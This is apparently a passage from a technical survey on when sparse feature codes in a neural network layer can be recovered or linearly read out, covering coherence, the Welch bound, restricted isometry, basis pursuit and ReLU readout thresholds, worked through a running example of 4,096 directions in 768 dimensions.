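Tropp derived both guarantees from a sharper test that applies to one support at a time. For each inactive direction, the test takes the closest combination of active directions and adds up the absolute values of its coefficients. If the total is below 1 for every inactive direction, both algorithms recover every code with that support. The test is nearly exact for orthogonal matching pursuit. If all k-sparse codes are unique and the test fails for some support, then some feature values on that support make the algorithm pick a wrong feature at its first step.

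### Adding up overlaps with the Babel function

Coherence depends only on the pair of directions that overlap most, so one pair can spoil the guarantee for a dictionary whose other directions are nearly perpendicular. Tropp therefore introduced the cumulative coherence μ₁(m), the largest sum of absolute overlaps between any one direction and m others. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it Tropp's Babel function. The name fits Tropp's comparison of overlapping directions to people who speak the same language. In this comparison, Russian is easier to tell from English than from Ukrainian.

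The total of m overlaps is at most mμ. Replacing multiples of μ by the actual totals in the earlier arguments gives a weaker requirement for both algorithms:

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1

In Tropp's example, the directions are signals that start at successive times and then decay, and two signals that start t steps apart overlap by β^t. With β = 1/5, the coherence is 0.2, which guarantees recovery only for up to two active features. But a signal's overlaps with all the others add up to less than 2β/(1 − β) = ½. The refined condition therefore holds for every k, and both algorithms recover any finite combination of these signals.

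The refinement helps here because each direction has only a few sizeable overlaps. This is possible because the example contains no superposition. The overlap totals stay below 1, so any finite number of the directions are linearly independent by diagonal dominance. When n is well above d, the overlaps cannot all be this concentrated.

### The square-root limit

The Welch bound says how small μ can be, so it also limits what the coherence condition can guarantee. Substituting it gives

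k < ½·(1 + √(d(n − 1)/(n − d)))

With twice as many directions as dimensions (n = 2d), the square root is about √(2d), so the largest guaranteed k is about 0.7√d. As n grows further, the square root falls towards √d and the largest guaranteed k towards ½√d. In 768 dimensions, the limit is 20 active features for 1,536 directions, 15 for 4,096, and 14 for any number above about 8,800. These figures are for directions whose overlaps are all as small as the Welch bound allows, so better packing cannot raise them.

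For the running example, the condition gives:

| 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions | Coherence | Largest k guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| At the Welch bound (no such set exists) | 0.0325 | 15 |
| Chosen from the Kerdock construction | 0.0625 | 8 |
| Random | 0.19 | 3 |

The coherence guarantee would cover 40 active features only if the coherence were below 1/79, or about 0.0127. By the Welch bound, at most 875 directions in 768 dimensions can have a coherence that low, only 14% more than the number of dimensions. To keep all 4,096 directions, the layer would need at least 2,474 dimensions.

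The Babel function doesn't remove the limit. By the total-overlap inequality behind the Welch bound, at least one direction has squared overlaps with the others that sum to at least (n − d)/d, which is 4.33 in the running example. For small k, the sum of that direction's k largest overlaps is smallest when all 4,095 are equal, and each is then at least the Welch bound of 0.0325. At k = 16, the two sums in the refined condition contain 31 overlaps, so their total is at least 31 × 0.0325, which is just over 1. No arrangement of 4,096 directions therefore passes the refined test with more than 15 active features.

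Ivanitskiy and colleagues computed how large the blocks of the Gram matrix can be while all of them remain strictly diagonally dominant. For an equiangular tight frame, this holds for every block with up to √(d(n − 1)/(n − d)) rows, rounded up. With the sizes in the running example, this would be 31 rows, enough to compare two codes of 15 features each. For a matrix of Gaussian entries, they proved that with at least 90% probability the largest such size is between ½√(d/ln(40n²)) and (3/2)√(5d), up to rounding. These bounds are 3 and 93 in the running example. Diagonal dominance therefore cannot take random matrices past the square-root limit either.

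A guarantee for real activation vectors must also allow for error. Tropp observed that exact sums of k < d directions have zero volume in the space, so a typical vector isn't exactly sparse. If μ₁(k) is at most ⅓, k steps of orthogonal matching pursuit produce an approximation whose error is at most √(1 + 6k) times that of the best k-term approximation. In the running example, even an arrangement at the Welch bound would meet this condition only up to k = 10, where the factor is 7.8. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) showed in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that recovery can be stable under noise when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is suitably structured.

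### Exponentially many directions, but few active at once

Packings of exponentially many directions have a fixed tolerance ε, so they guarantee recovery when the number of active features k is below (1 + 1/ε)/2, or about 1/(2ε). This limit does not depend on the dimension d. At ε = 0.1 it is 5 active features, even at the width of GPT-3, where at least 2 × 10²⁶ directions fit.

Guaranteeing recovery for a larger k requires ε to be just under 1/(2k − 1), and the random argument then gives only about ½·exp(d/(2(2k − 1)²)) directions. For k = 40, the formula gives a single direction at d = 12,288, and it gives more directions than the coordinate axes only when d is above roughly 158,000. A layer can therefore have exponentially many directions with a coherence guarantee only if the number of active features stays small compared with √d.

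### When a dictionary fails the test

The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so 40 active features may still be recoverable from a dictionary for which it guarantees recovery of only 3 or 15. Shi and colleagues explain that the Welch bound limits the coherence guarantee, not recovery itself. For random directions in the running example, the coherence condition guarantees unique codes up to k = 3, while the spark guarantees them up to k = 384. Wang and colleagues tested their autoencoders on artificial data with 100 random directions in 80 dimensions and five active features. A typical dictionary of this kind has a coherence of about 0.4, which guarantees recovery only when a single feature is active, but its spark of 81 guarantees that codes with up to 40 active features are unique.

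Knowing more about a dictionary's structure can also raise the guaranteed k. For a union of two orthonormal bases, Tropp gives the condition k < (√2 − ½)/μ for both algorithms, nearly twice the general limit. In 768 dimensions, the coordinate axes and scaled Hadamard columns form such a dictionary of 1,536 directions. The general condition guarantees recovery of up to 14 active features, and the two-basis condition guarantees up to 25. Codes with up to 27 active features are unique, but the two-basis condition does not guarantee that either algorithm finds those with 26 or 27.

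No general condition based on μ alone can be better. For d + 1 directions toward the corners of a regular simplex, the coherence is 1/d and the spark is d + 1, so the bound spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ holds with equality. Tropp's example of failure at the square-root scale uses a dictionary of single spikes and pure sine waves. When d is a perfect square, √d evenly spaced spikes add up to the same signal as √d sine waves.

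The same thing happens in the Kerdock construction, which uses real directions. Each of its 256-dimensional blocks contains the coordinate axes and the columns of a Hadamard matrix with entries ±1/16. In the standard version, the coordinates and columns both have eight-bit labels, and an entry is negative when the number of positions where both labels have a 1 is odd. The 16 columns whose labels end in 0000 then have the same sum as the 16 coordinate axes whose labels begin with 0000. In each of those 16 coordinates, all the columns' entries are +1/16 and sum to 1. In every other coordinate, half the entries are positive and half are negative, so they cancel.

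If a selection of 4,096 Kerdock directions includes both of these bases, two disjoint groups of 16 features, all with value 1, produce the same activation vector. No decoder can tell the two groups apart, even if feature values are restricted to be nonnegative. With this dictionary, it is therefore impossible to recover every input with 16 active features exactly, let alone every input with 40. Random directions have three times the coherence, yet all their codes with up to 384 active features are unique.

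A unique code can still be impractical to recover. Two different codes may produce activation vectors so close together that a little noise makes them indistinguishable, and finding the right code may require a search too large to carry out. A useful guarantee for 40 active features must ensure that different sparse codes produce clearly different activation vectors, which requires a condition on whole groups of directions.

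## Restricted isometry and recovery beyond the coherence limit

In 2005 Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced a condition on groups of directions instead of pairs. A matrix W has the restricted isometry property of order k if it nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector. The restricted isometry constant δₖ is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most k nonzero entries, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.

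The constant δₖ can also be computed from the Gram matrix. Each choice of k directions gives a k-by-k block of inner products. For unit vectors x supported on those k features, ‖Wx‖² ranges from the block's smallest eigenvalue to its largest. So δₖ is the greatest distance from 1 of any eigenvalue of any such block. A block of two directions with overlap μ has eigenvalues 1 − μ and 1 + μ, so δ₂ equals the coherence.

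For recovery, the relevant order is usually 2k, as with the spark. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no two k-sparse codes share an activation vector. Unlike the spark, δ₂ₖ also limits how close two activation vectors can be. The squared distance between them is at least 1 − δ₂ₖ times the squared distance between their codes, so a little noise cannot make very different codes indistinguishable.

### Why signs matter

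The simplest bound on δₖ comes from Gershgorin's circle theorem, which places every eigenvalue of a block within (k − 1)μ of 1. This is the diagonal-dominance argument behind the coherence condition, and it assumes that overlaps add up without cancelling. For 80 random directions from the running example, with μ = 0.19, it allows eigenvalues as far as 15 from 1, which is too loose to be useful.

The actual eigenvalues are much closer to 1. For a unit vector x,

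‖Wx‖² = 1 + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Suppose that x has 80 equal entries and every overlap has size 0.036. If all the overlaps are positive, the sum is 2.85. If their signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and the sum is typically about 0.05. Other choices of x can match the signs better, but only to a limited extent, because 80 coefficients cannot match 3,160 independent signs. By random-matrix theory, the eigenvalues of a typical block lie between about (1 − √(k/d))² and (1 + √(k/d))², which is 0.46 to 1.75 for 80 directions in 768 dimensions.

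### From restricted isometry to basis pursuit

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove in *Mathematics of Data Science* that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x if δ₂ₖ is below ⅓. As in the coherence proof, it is enough to show that for every nonzero vector v with Wv = 0, the k largest absolute values of its entries sum to less than half of ‖v‖₁, the sum of all the absolute values.

To show that v is spread out in this way, sort its entries by size and cut them into groups of k: v₀ holds the k largest, v₁ the next k, and so on. Since Wv = 0, Wv₀ is minus the sum of the other Wvⱼ. Restricted isometry limits the inner product of Wv₀ with each Wvⱼ to δ‖v₀‖‖vⱼ‖, where δ = δ₂ₖ, because the two groups together involve at most 2k features. This gives

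(1 − δ)‖v₀‖² ≤ ‖Wv₀‖² ≤ δ‖v₀‖(‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖ + …)

No entry of a group is larger in magnitude than the average magnitude in the group before it, so ‖vⱼ‖ is at most ‖vⱼ₋₁‖₁/√k. The bracket is therefore at most ‖v‖₁/√k. It follows that ‖v₀‖₁ is at most √k‖v₀‖, which is at most δ/(1 − δ) times ‖v‖₁. When δ is below ⅓, δ/(1 − δ) is less than one half.

In *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, Cai and Zhang (2013) used a better argument to raise the threshold to 1/√2, or about 0.707. They proved that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector when δ₂ₖ < 1/√2, and that no larger constant works for all k. For any ε > 0 and any k ≥ 5/ε, there is a matrix with δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 + ε for which basis pursuit fails to recover some k-sparse vector. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009) credits Davies and Gribonval with earlier examples of failure at this threshold.

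Cai and Zhang's theorem also covers noise and codes that are only roughly sparse, using a version of basis pursuit that lets the reconstruction differ from h by up to the length of the noise. With δ₂ₖ = ½, noise of length ε adds at most about 12ε to the error in x. Features outside the k largest add at most 7.6/√k times the sum of their absolute values. Neither factor grows with k, whereas the corresponding factor in Tropp's coherence guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit was √(1 + 6k).

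### Random directions

Candès, Justin Romberg and Tao, and independently David Donoho, showed in 2006 that random matrices go far beyond the square-root limit. Garg and colleagues restate the result for neural features: there is a W with

d = O(k·log(n/k))

for which basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x exactly. A matrix of independent Gaussian entries has this property with high probability. The guarantee is uniform, in that a single draw of W serves all supports and all feature values. Under the coherence condition, d has to grow like k². Here it grows like k, up to a logarithm.

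The logarithm comes from counting supports. The probability that a given block of a Gaussian matrix has an eigenvalue far from 1 falls exponentially with d. There are at most (en/k)ᵏ supports of size k, a number whose logarithm is k·ln(en/k). Once d exceeds a large enough multiple of k·ln(en/k), the failure probabilities of all the blocks sum to nearly zero.

For the running example, k·ln(n/k) is 40 × ln(102.4), or about 185, and the layer's 768 dimensions are 4.1 times that. The theorem requires d to be at least C·k·log(n/k) for some constant C, so it covers the example if C is 2 but not if C is 10. The textbook by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, like most accounts, gives no value for C. Sharper results exist in other regimes. *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices* (2026) gives an exact limiting threshold for the restricted isometry of Gaussian matrices, with an explicit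 constant for basis pursuit, but for a fixed k as n tends to infinity and d grows in proportion to log n.

A set of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions fails the sharp condition at k = 40. For any one direction and the 79 others that overlap with it most in absolute value, the squares of the 79 overlaps sum to about 0.75. A standard random-matrix calculation then puts the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of these 80 directions between roughly 0.37 and 2.4, so δ₈₀ is at least 1.4. Multiplying all the directions by a common factor does not affect whether basis pursuit succeeds, so we can choose the factor that minimizes the constant. Even then, these 80 directions keep it at about 0.73 or higher, above the 0.707 allowed, and some other sets of 80 probably give a larger value.

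The usual restricted isometry argument therefore does not guarantee recovery of 40 active features at this width, even though the scaling looks favourable. Basis pursuit may still succeed on every input. Cai and Zhang's threshold is sharp in the sense that recovery fails for some matrix just above it, but recovery need not fail for every such matrix.

### Low coherence with forty dependent directions

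Good packing does not guarantee restricted isometry. Kümmerle and Mixon (2026), in *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))*, observe that arrangements with minimal coherence often contain linearly dependent sets of only about √d directions. The Kerdock construction contains such small dependent sets, as do the Steiner equiangular tight frames that Fickus, Mixon and Tremain described in 2012. One of these Steiner frames has almost the same dimensions as the running example.

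One construction gives 1,600 unit directions in 780 dimensions. It starts with 40 points and assigns one coordinate to each of their 780 pairs. Each point belongs to 39 pairs, so it has 39 coordinates. Deleting the first row of a 40-by-40 Hadamard matrix (entries ±1, perpendicular rows and columns) whose first row is all ones leaves 40 columns of 39 entries each. Each combination of a point and a column gives one direction, which has the column's entries on the point's 39 coordinates and zeros elsewhere, all divided by √39.

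Two directions from the same point have inner product −1/39, because the full Hadamard columns were perpendicular and the deleted row contributed 1. Two directions from different points share a single coordinate, so their inner product is ±1/39. Every overlap therefore has size 1/39 (about 0.0256), which equals the Welch bound.

But each remaining row of the Hadamard matrix is perpendicular to the row of ones, so its entries sum to zero, and the 40 directions of any one point add up to the zero vector. The activation is therefore the same when all 40 of those features have value 1 as when no feature is active. Hence δ₄₀ is at least 1, and no decoder can recover every input with 40 active features. The coherence condition guarantees recovery for up to 19 active features in this frame, but with 20 active features of either sign, two different codes can produce the same activation.

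### The cost of certainty

Random directions usually have nearly the best possible restricted isometry constants, but a particular draw might not, and checking is hard. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that the general problem is NP-hard, by showing that a fast test for restricted isometry would give a fast test for the spark.

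Their proof starts from a matrix of whole numbers and scales it down until it cannot lengthen any vector, so only the lower inequality matters. If some K columns are dependent, that inequality fails for every δ below 1. If no K columns are dependent, the Gram matrix of any K unscaled columns has a positive whole-number determinant, so its smallest eigenvalue cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. For δ close enough to 1, restricted isometry of order K therefore holds exactly when the spark exceeds K. This result concerns the worst case, and the check is easy for some matrices, for instance when the coherence is low and k is small.

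*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that random matrices are not easier to check than specially built ones. A certifier that never approves a bad matrix and approves most Gaussian ones must be able to distinguish an ordinary Gaussian matrix from one altered so that a hidden k-sparse vector maps almost to zero. For k well above √d, the paper shows that a broad class of algorithms, those based on low-degree polynomials in the entries, needs time of about n^(k²/d) to do this, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. An algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias achieves this time. It is only a conjecture that no other kind of algorithm is faster, but the conjecture fits many similar problems.

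In the running example, the order k is 80, so k²/d is 8.3 and n^(k²/d) is about 10³⁰. This is only a rough estimate because of the hidden factors. Refuting the property can take far less computation, since one bad block is enough to disprove it.

### Explicit constructions

Instead of checking a random matrix, one can construct a matrix that provably works. A construction is explicit if an algorithm can compute the entries without randomness in a reasonable time. For years every explicit construction relied on coherence, and so was proven to work only for k up to about √d, a limit called the square-root bottleneck. *Explicit constructions of RIP matrices and related problems* (Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues, 2011) was the first to pass it. The matrix columns are complex waves with quadratic phases, and the proof uses additive combinatorics to show that the phases cancel when overlaps between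 columns are summed. *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (Mixon, 2014) generalised the argument and tuned it for the largest gain in k.

The gain over √d was tiny. According to Kümmerle and Mixon, the first version reached k = d^(½ + 5.51 × 10⁻²⁸). Ford, Kutzarova and Shakan (2022) raised the exponent to ½ + 8.15 × 10⁻⁸. Even at d = 10¹⁰⁰, the larger exponent improves on √d by only 0.002%.

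In November 2026 the exponent rose to ⅔. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the theorem in one attempt, Kümmerle and Mixon worked out why the proof succeeds, and AI agents formalised the results in the proof checker Lean. The new construction has many small overlaps, of size about d^(−2/3), and a few large ones, of size about d^(−1/3), so its coherence is not low. By Gershgorin's theorem, the small overlaps in any block of k directions can move an eigenvalue by at most about k·d^(−2/3). The theorem gives too weak a bound for the large overlaps, but they are sparse enough that a block of k directions contains at most about k^(3/2) of them, which limits their effect to about √k·d^(−1/3), up to logarithms. Both effects vanish if k stays somewhat below d^(2/3).

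This proof does not use the signs of the overlaps, so cancellation is not the only way to get past √d, contrary to what specialists had believed. Kümmerle and Mixon also proved that arguments that don't use the signs cannot go beyond d^(2/3) when n is much larger than d, and that their own matrices lose the restricted isometry property there. Finding an explicit construction with a higher exponent remains an open problem.

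None of this helps at the width of a real layer. With the parameters in the proof, the guaranteed k exceeds √d only when d is around 10⁶⁰, and the number of directions per dimension grows only logarithmically.

### Most supports instead of all

The Steiner frame has only 40 groups of 40 dependent directions among roughly 10⁸⁰ possible supports of size 40, so a random support will practically never be one of them. Joel Tropp showed in 2008 that randomly chosen blocks of a dictionary can be well conditioned even when some blocks are not. Candès and Plan used this approach in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ₁ minimization* (2008) to prove a recovery theorem for noisy data.

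They assume that every support of size k is equally likely and that each active feature is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the rest. The sizes of the values are arbitrary. The dictionary has to meet two conditions:

μ ≤ A/log n and k ≤ c·n/(‖W‖²·log n)

Here A and c are constants, and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The coherence condition is mild because it requires overlaps below a multiple of 1/log n, rather than 1/k. ‖W‖² is large when many directions are partly aligned with the same line. Tight frames attain its smallest possible value, n/d, and random directions come close. For tight frames, the second condition becomes k ≤ c·d/log n.

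The lasso is a form of basis pursuit that trades reconstruction error against the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Under these conditions it finds exactly the right support with high probability, provided that every active value exceeds 8σ√(2·ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. For n = 4,096 this threshold is about 33σ, slightly more than the typical length of the noise vector in 768 dimensions. Candès and Plan add that stronger assumptions lower it to nearly 4σ. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer quote a similar theorem for basis pursuit on noiseless data.

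Random signs help because they make the terms in the recovery test mostly cancel, rather than add up in absolute value. Tropp's test for a single support approximates each inactive direction as well as possible by a combination of the active ones, and requires the absolute values of the coefficients to sum to less than 1. If the signs of the feature values are known, a weaker test is enough for basis pursuit. Each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of its feature, and the sum must lie between −1 and 1.

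In the running example with random directions, the absolute values typically total about 1.2, so Tropp's test fails. The signed total typically has a magnitude of only about 0.23, and it falls outside the permitted range for about 2 in 100,000 inactive directions. Since there are 4,056 inactive directions, roughly 92% of inputs with 40 active features pass the signed test for every one of them. Basis pursuit recovers all of these inputs exactly, and perhaps most of the others, since the signed test is sufficient but not necessary. The estimate also applies when all feature values are positive, because the terms in the total still have random signs when the directions are random.

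However, Candès and Plan's theorem requires random signs when the dictionary is fixed, and features in a network are usually nonnegative. It also requires random supports, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer consider hard to justify for real signals. They give the example of natural images, whose large wavelet coefficients cluster along edges. They add that the known stability guarantees for random supports are weaker than those from restricted isometry. When training places features that are often active together close to one another, as it did with "December" and "Christmas" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, the supports in practice may be much less favourable than uniformly random ones.

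## Reading features in one linear or ReLU step

Basis pursuit solves an optimization problem for every activation vector. A neuron in the next layer only takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a bias and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder does the same for each learned direction, or keeps only the k largest sums. The next layer and the autoencoder may therefore be unable to read features that basis pursuit can recover.

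### Linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation is the additive model h = Wx. Linear accessibility also requires that a fixed weighted sum of the activations gives the value of each feature. Every feature i needs a probe, a vector vᵢ with

|⟨vᵢ, Wx⟩ − xᵢ| < ε

for every k-sparse x with values between −1 and 1. Write Mᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ for the response of probe i to feature j. The matrix M = VᵀW must be close to 1 on its diagonal. In each row, no k off-diagonal entries may add up to ε or more in absolute value.

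The simplest construction uses each feature's own direction as its probe and keeps all overlaps below ε/k. Random sign vectors achieve this once d is about 4k²·ln(n)/ε², so

d = O(k²·log n)

dimensions are enough for a fixed ε. If k is also fixed, the number of accessible features can grow exponentially with d. The constants are large, though. For n = 4,096, k = 40 and ε = ½, the formula asks for 213,000 dimensions, when 4,096 perpendicular directions would do the job perfectly. With these values of k and ε, the construction saves dimensions only above roughly 325,000 features.

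No cleverer choice of directions and probes can do much better. Garg and colleagues proved that linear accessibility requires

d = Ω((k²/log k)·log(n/k))

with a constant that depends on ε. Their proof assumes that d is smaller than this and finds an input that breaks one of the probes. It has three steps.

1. Call two features an interfering pair if either one's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k. M has rank at most d, and so does every block of M that uses the same features for its rows and columns. Alon's rank bound, which also limits nearly orthogonal sets, then implies that every group of n/(4k + 1) features contains an interfering pair.
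2. Draw a graph with a dot for each feature and a line for each interfering pair. By Turán's theorem, a graph in which every group of this size contains a line must have many lines in total. There are enough of them here that some probe responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
3. At least k of these responses have the same sign. Switching on those k features, with the probe's own feature off, produces a reading larger than ε in size, which contradicts linear accessibility.

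Applying Alon's bound to the whole matrix would guarantee only one interfering pair, and the resulting bound would not grow with k. The theorem requires n > 5k³/ε², which is 1.28 million for k = 40 and ε = ½, so it does not cover the running example.

Adding a bias and an activation function does not change the scaling. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1, and that the output of an increasing activation function is positive exactly when the feature is active. The weighted sum inside the function must then be larger for every input with the feature than for any input without it, so a threshold on the sum alone separates the two groups. Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for such thresholds. This is consistent with the ReLU's large advantage when two features share one dimension, because that advantage was in average error over random inputs, while the bound concerns the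 worst-case input. The bound doesn't apply to decoders with a hidden layer, which Garg and colleagues leave as an open problem.

### Feature directions may point almost the same way

Linear accessibility limits how much each probe overlaps with the directions of other features, but doesn't directly limit how much the feature directions overlap with each other. For example, two feature directions in a plane can be 30 degrees apart and still be perfectly readable if each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

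Garg and colleagues extend this to any number of features. They start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₙ and two further vectors a and b that are nearly orthogonal to all of them and to each other, and set

wᵢ = cᵢ + λa and vᵢ = cᵢ + λb

With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes, but a feature's direction and its probe have a cosine of only about 0.1. ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is still nearly equal to ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩, because the large shared part of the directions is almost perpendicular to every probe. If a and b occupy two extra dimensions of their own, the two are exactly equal. The coherence of this dictionary is about 0.9, so the coherence condition guarantees recovery only when a single feature is active, although linear probes can read many at once.

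The example depends on its directions and probes being long, with length √10. Longer probes also amplify noise. If all directions and probes have length at most γ, the cosine between a feature's direction and its probe must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, each probe has to line up with its own feature's direction, and the directions of different features have to become perpendicular.

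Sparse autoencoders learn one set of vectors for encoding and another for decoding, and researchers have disagreed about which set contains the true feature directions. Under linear accessibility, a feature has a direction that it adds to the activation vector and a probe that reads it, and the two can differ.

### A floor under every linear readout

The freedom to choose probes does not remove the total-overlap inequality behind the Welch bound. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a version for arbitrary probes. If every probe responds to its own feature with exactly 1, then

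Σᵢ≠ⱼ Mᵢⱼ² ≥ n(n − d)/d

The proof is the one for the Gram matrix, with singular values in place of eigenvalues because M need not be symmetric.

The condition on the diagonal matters because shrinking a probe shrinks all its responses. Shi and colleagues show that, for a tight frame and uncorrelated features with equal variance, the best linear readout reduces squared error by a factor of n/d (5.3 in the running example) compared with using the feature directions themselves. It does this by multiplying every reading by d/n, or 0.19. This shrinks the signal and the interference equally, so active features are no easier to distinguish from inactive ones.

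The floor also sets a definite limit in the running example. The relevant features are the k − 1 others to which a probe responds most strongly in absolute value. Switching on those with positive responses raises the reading above 0 when the probe's own feature is off, and switching on those with negative responses lowers it below 1 when the probe's own feature is on. A threshold can separate the two cases only if the k − 1 absolute values add up to less than 1. By the argument that limited the Babel function, at least one probe has 31 responses whose absolute values add up to more than 1, so no threshold can separate the cases for that probe once k reaches 32.

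So no one-step readout with an increasing activation function can identify the active features on every input with up to 32 of them, whatever the directions, probes and biases. By the same calculation, 40 active features would require at least 1,110 dimensions. This limit doesn't apply to basis pursuit, because it is not a one-step readout.

Borobia and colleagues also find the best probes for a given dictionary. The leverage of feature i is hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ. For a probe whose response to feature i is 1, the smallest possible sum of squared responses to the other features is 1/hᵢ − 1. The leverages add up to d, so a dictionary reaches the floor exactly when every leverage equals d/n.

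Reaching the floor is weak evidence of a good arrangement. In seven tests with different d and n, random dictionaries came within 0.05% of it. A dictionary made of several copies of the same orthonormal basis also reaches it, even though some of its features have identical directions, so no decoder can distinguish them.

### An exact test for the ReLU readout

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b) from the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, which uses each feature's own direction as its probe. Features are 0 or 1, and the output must be positive for exactly the active features. They give an easily computed test for whether some bias achieves this on every input with up to k active features.

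For unit directions, the highest reading an inactive feature can have is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps with other features. The lowest reading of the same feature when it is active is 1 minus the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable bias exists exactly when the first number is below the second, so every feature must satisfy

(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps) < 1

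If one sign has too few overlaps, the missing terms count as zero. The condition is necessary and sufficient. Unlike spark and restricted isometry, it needs only the inner products between pairs of directions.

Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane show how the test depends on the signs of the overlaps. All their overlaps are −½, so the first sum is zero and the test passes for k = 2. Even a bias of zero works. One active feature gives readings of 1, −½ and −½, and two active features give ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU removes the negative readings, leaving exactly the active features. When two are active, however, both come out as ½ instead of 1.

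The sum in the test contains at most 2k − 1 overlaps, so the classical coherence condition μ(2k − 1) < 1 is always enough to pass it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary for equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 directions, because the signs of the overlaps are balanced enough for the worst case to occur. The largest k for such a frame is therefore ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋. A frame with the dimensions of the running example, if one exists, would allow 15 active features.

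Their example is a frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. The theorem guarantees recovery of up to three active features. With three active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for an active one. With four active, the readout can be 4/7 for an inactive feature and 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 for an active one, so no threshold works for every input.

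In the paper's figure, the same frame correctly recovers six active features with a threshold of 6/7. An inactive feature's six overlaps of 1/7 cannot add up to more than this threshold, so there are no false alarms. An active feature exceeds it only if at least three of its overlaps with the other five active features are positive. This holds for all six features in the figure, but that input is unusually favourable. The directions in this frame sum to zero, so each has 21 positive and 28 negative overlaps. If the signs were independent draws in those proportions, only about 2% of groups of six would satisfy the condition. Lower thresholds would work more often, but would still fail for most groups.

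Random directions do worse than equiangular frames in the worst case. For matrices with Gaussian entries, Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee recovery with high probability for k up to a multiple of √(d/log n). In the running example, random directions would pass the exact test for k = 3 or 4 but not for k = 5, where the two sums for a typical feature total about 1.07.

Probes that differ from the feature directions might do better, and Borobia and colleagues provide an exact test for those too. No threshold on a weighted sum can detect feature i if some weighted average of activation vectors with the feature equals some weighted average of vectors without it. Conversely, if no such averages coincide, a suitable probe exists. One linear program per feature decides the question:

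κᵢ = min over z of max(Σ zⱼ⁺, 1 + Σ zⱼ⁻), subject to Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼwⱼ = wᵢ and |zⱼ| ≤ 1

Here zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of zⱼ. A probe can detect feature i on every input with up to k active features exactly when k is below κᵢ. For the three directions in the plane, κᵢ is 3, so the ReLU readout cannot handle more than two active features with any choice of probes.

Borobia and colleagues computed the smallest κᵢ for random dictionaries with twice as many features as dimensions. It averaged 3.2 for d = 50, 4.4 for d = 100, 6.2 for d = 200 and 8.9 for d = 400, so it grew as d^0.498. Better probes therefore don't seem to change the square-root scaling for random directions.

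Training the directions helped somewhat. In small networks trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, the corresponding values were 4.5, 6.0, 8.0 and 10.5. In networks trained on the squared error, the values stayed close to 1 at all four widths, so at least one feature became unreadable as soon as two features could be active. This happened mainly because some feature directions were much shorter than others.

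### Guarantees for random supports

Most inputs are much less demanding than the worst one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also analyse the case where each feature is active independently with probability p. They set the bias to subtract the average interference and then half of the signal. For unit directions, the readout then identifies exactly the active features with probability at least 1 − δ if

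p ≤ (1/‖W‖²)·(1/(8·ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6)

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. For a tight frame, ‖W‖² is n/d, so the expected number of active features k = pn can be as high as

d·(1/(8·ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6)

If μ is small compared with 1/log n, this is of order d/log n, far above the √d of the worst case.

The constants cancel this advantage in the running example. Take δ = 0.1 and suppose a tight frame could reach the Welch bound. The first term in the bracket is 0.0110 and the second is 0.0054, so the formula permits 4.3 active features on average. With the same hypothetical frame, the exact test guarantees recovery for every input with up to 15 active features. With the Kerdock construction's coherence of 0.0625, the formula permits fewer than 0.5 active features on average. With random directions, the bracket is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Reaching an average of 40 active features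 would take about 3,850 dimensions, nearly as many as there are features.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, makes the directions random instead of the support. The set of active features is fixed in advance, and their values can be anything between −1 and 1 as long as they don't depend on the directions. The interfering terms then mostly cancel, and the probability that any of the n readings is wrong by ε or more is at most 2n·exp(−dε²/(2k)). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

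d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ)

At a fixed tolerance, d therefore needs to grow only as k·log n. The result also holds with noise of size at most order 1/√(log n) in each coordinate.

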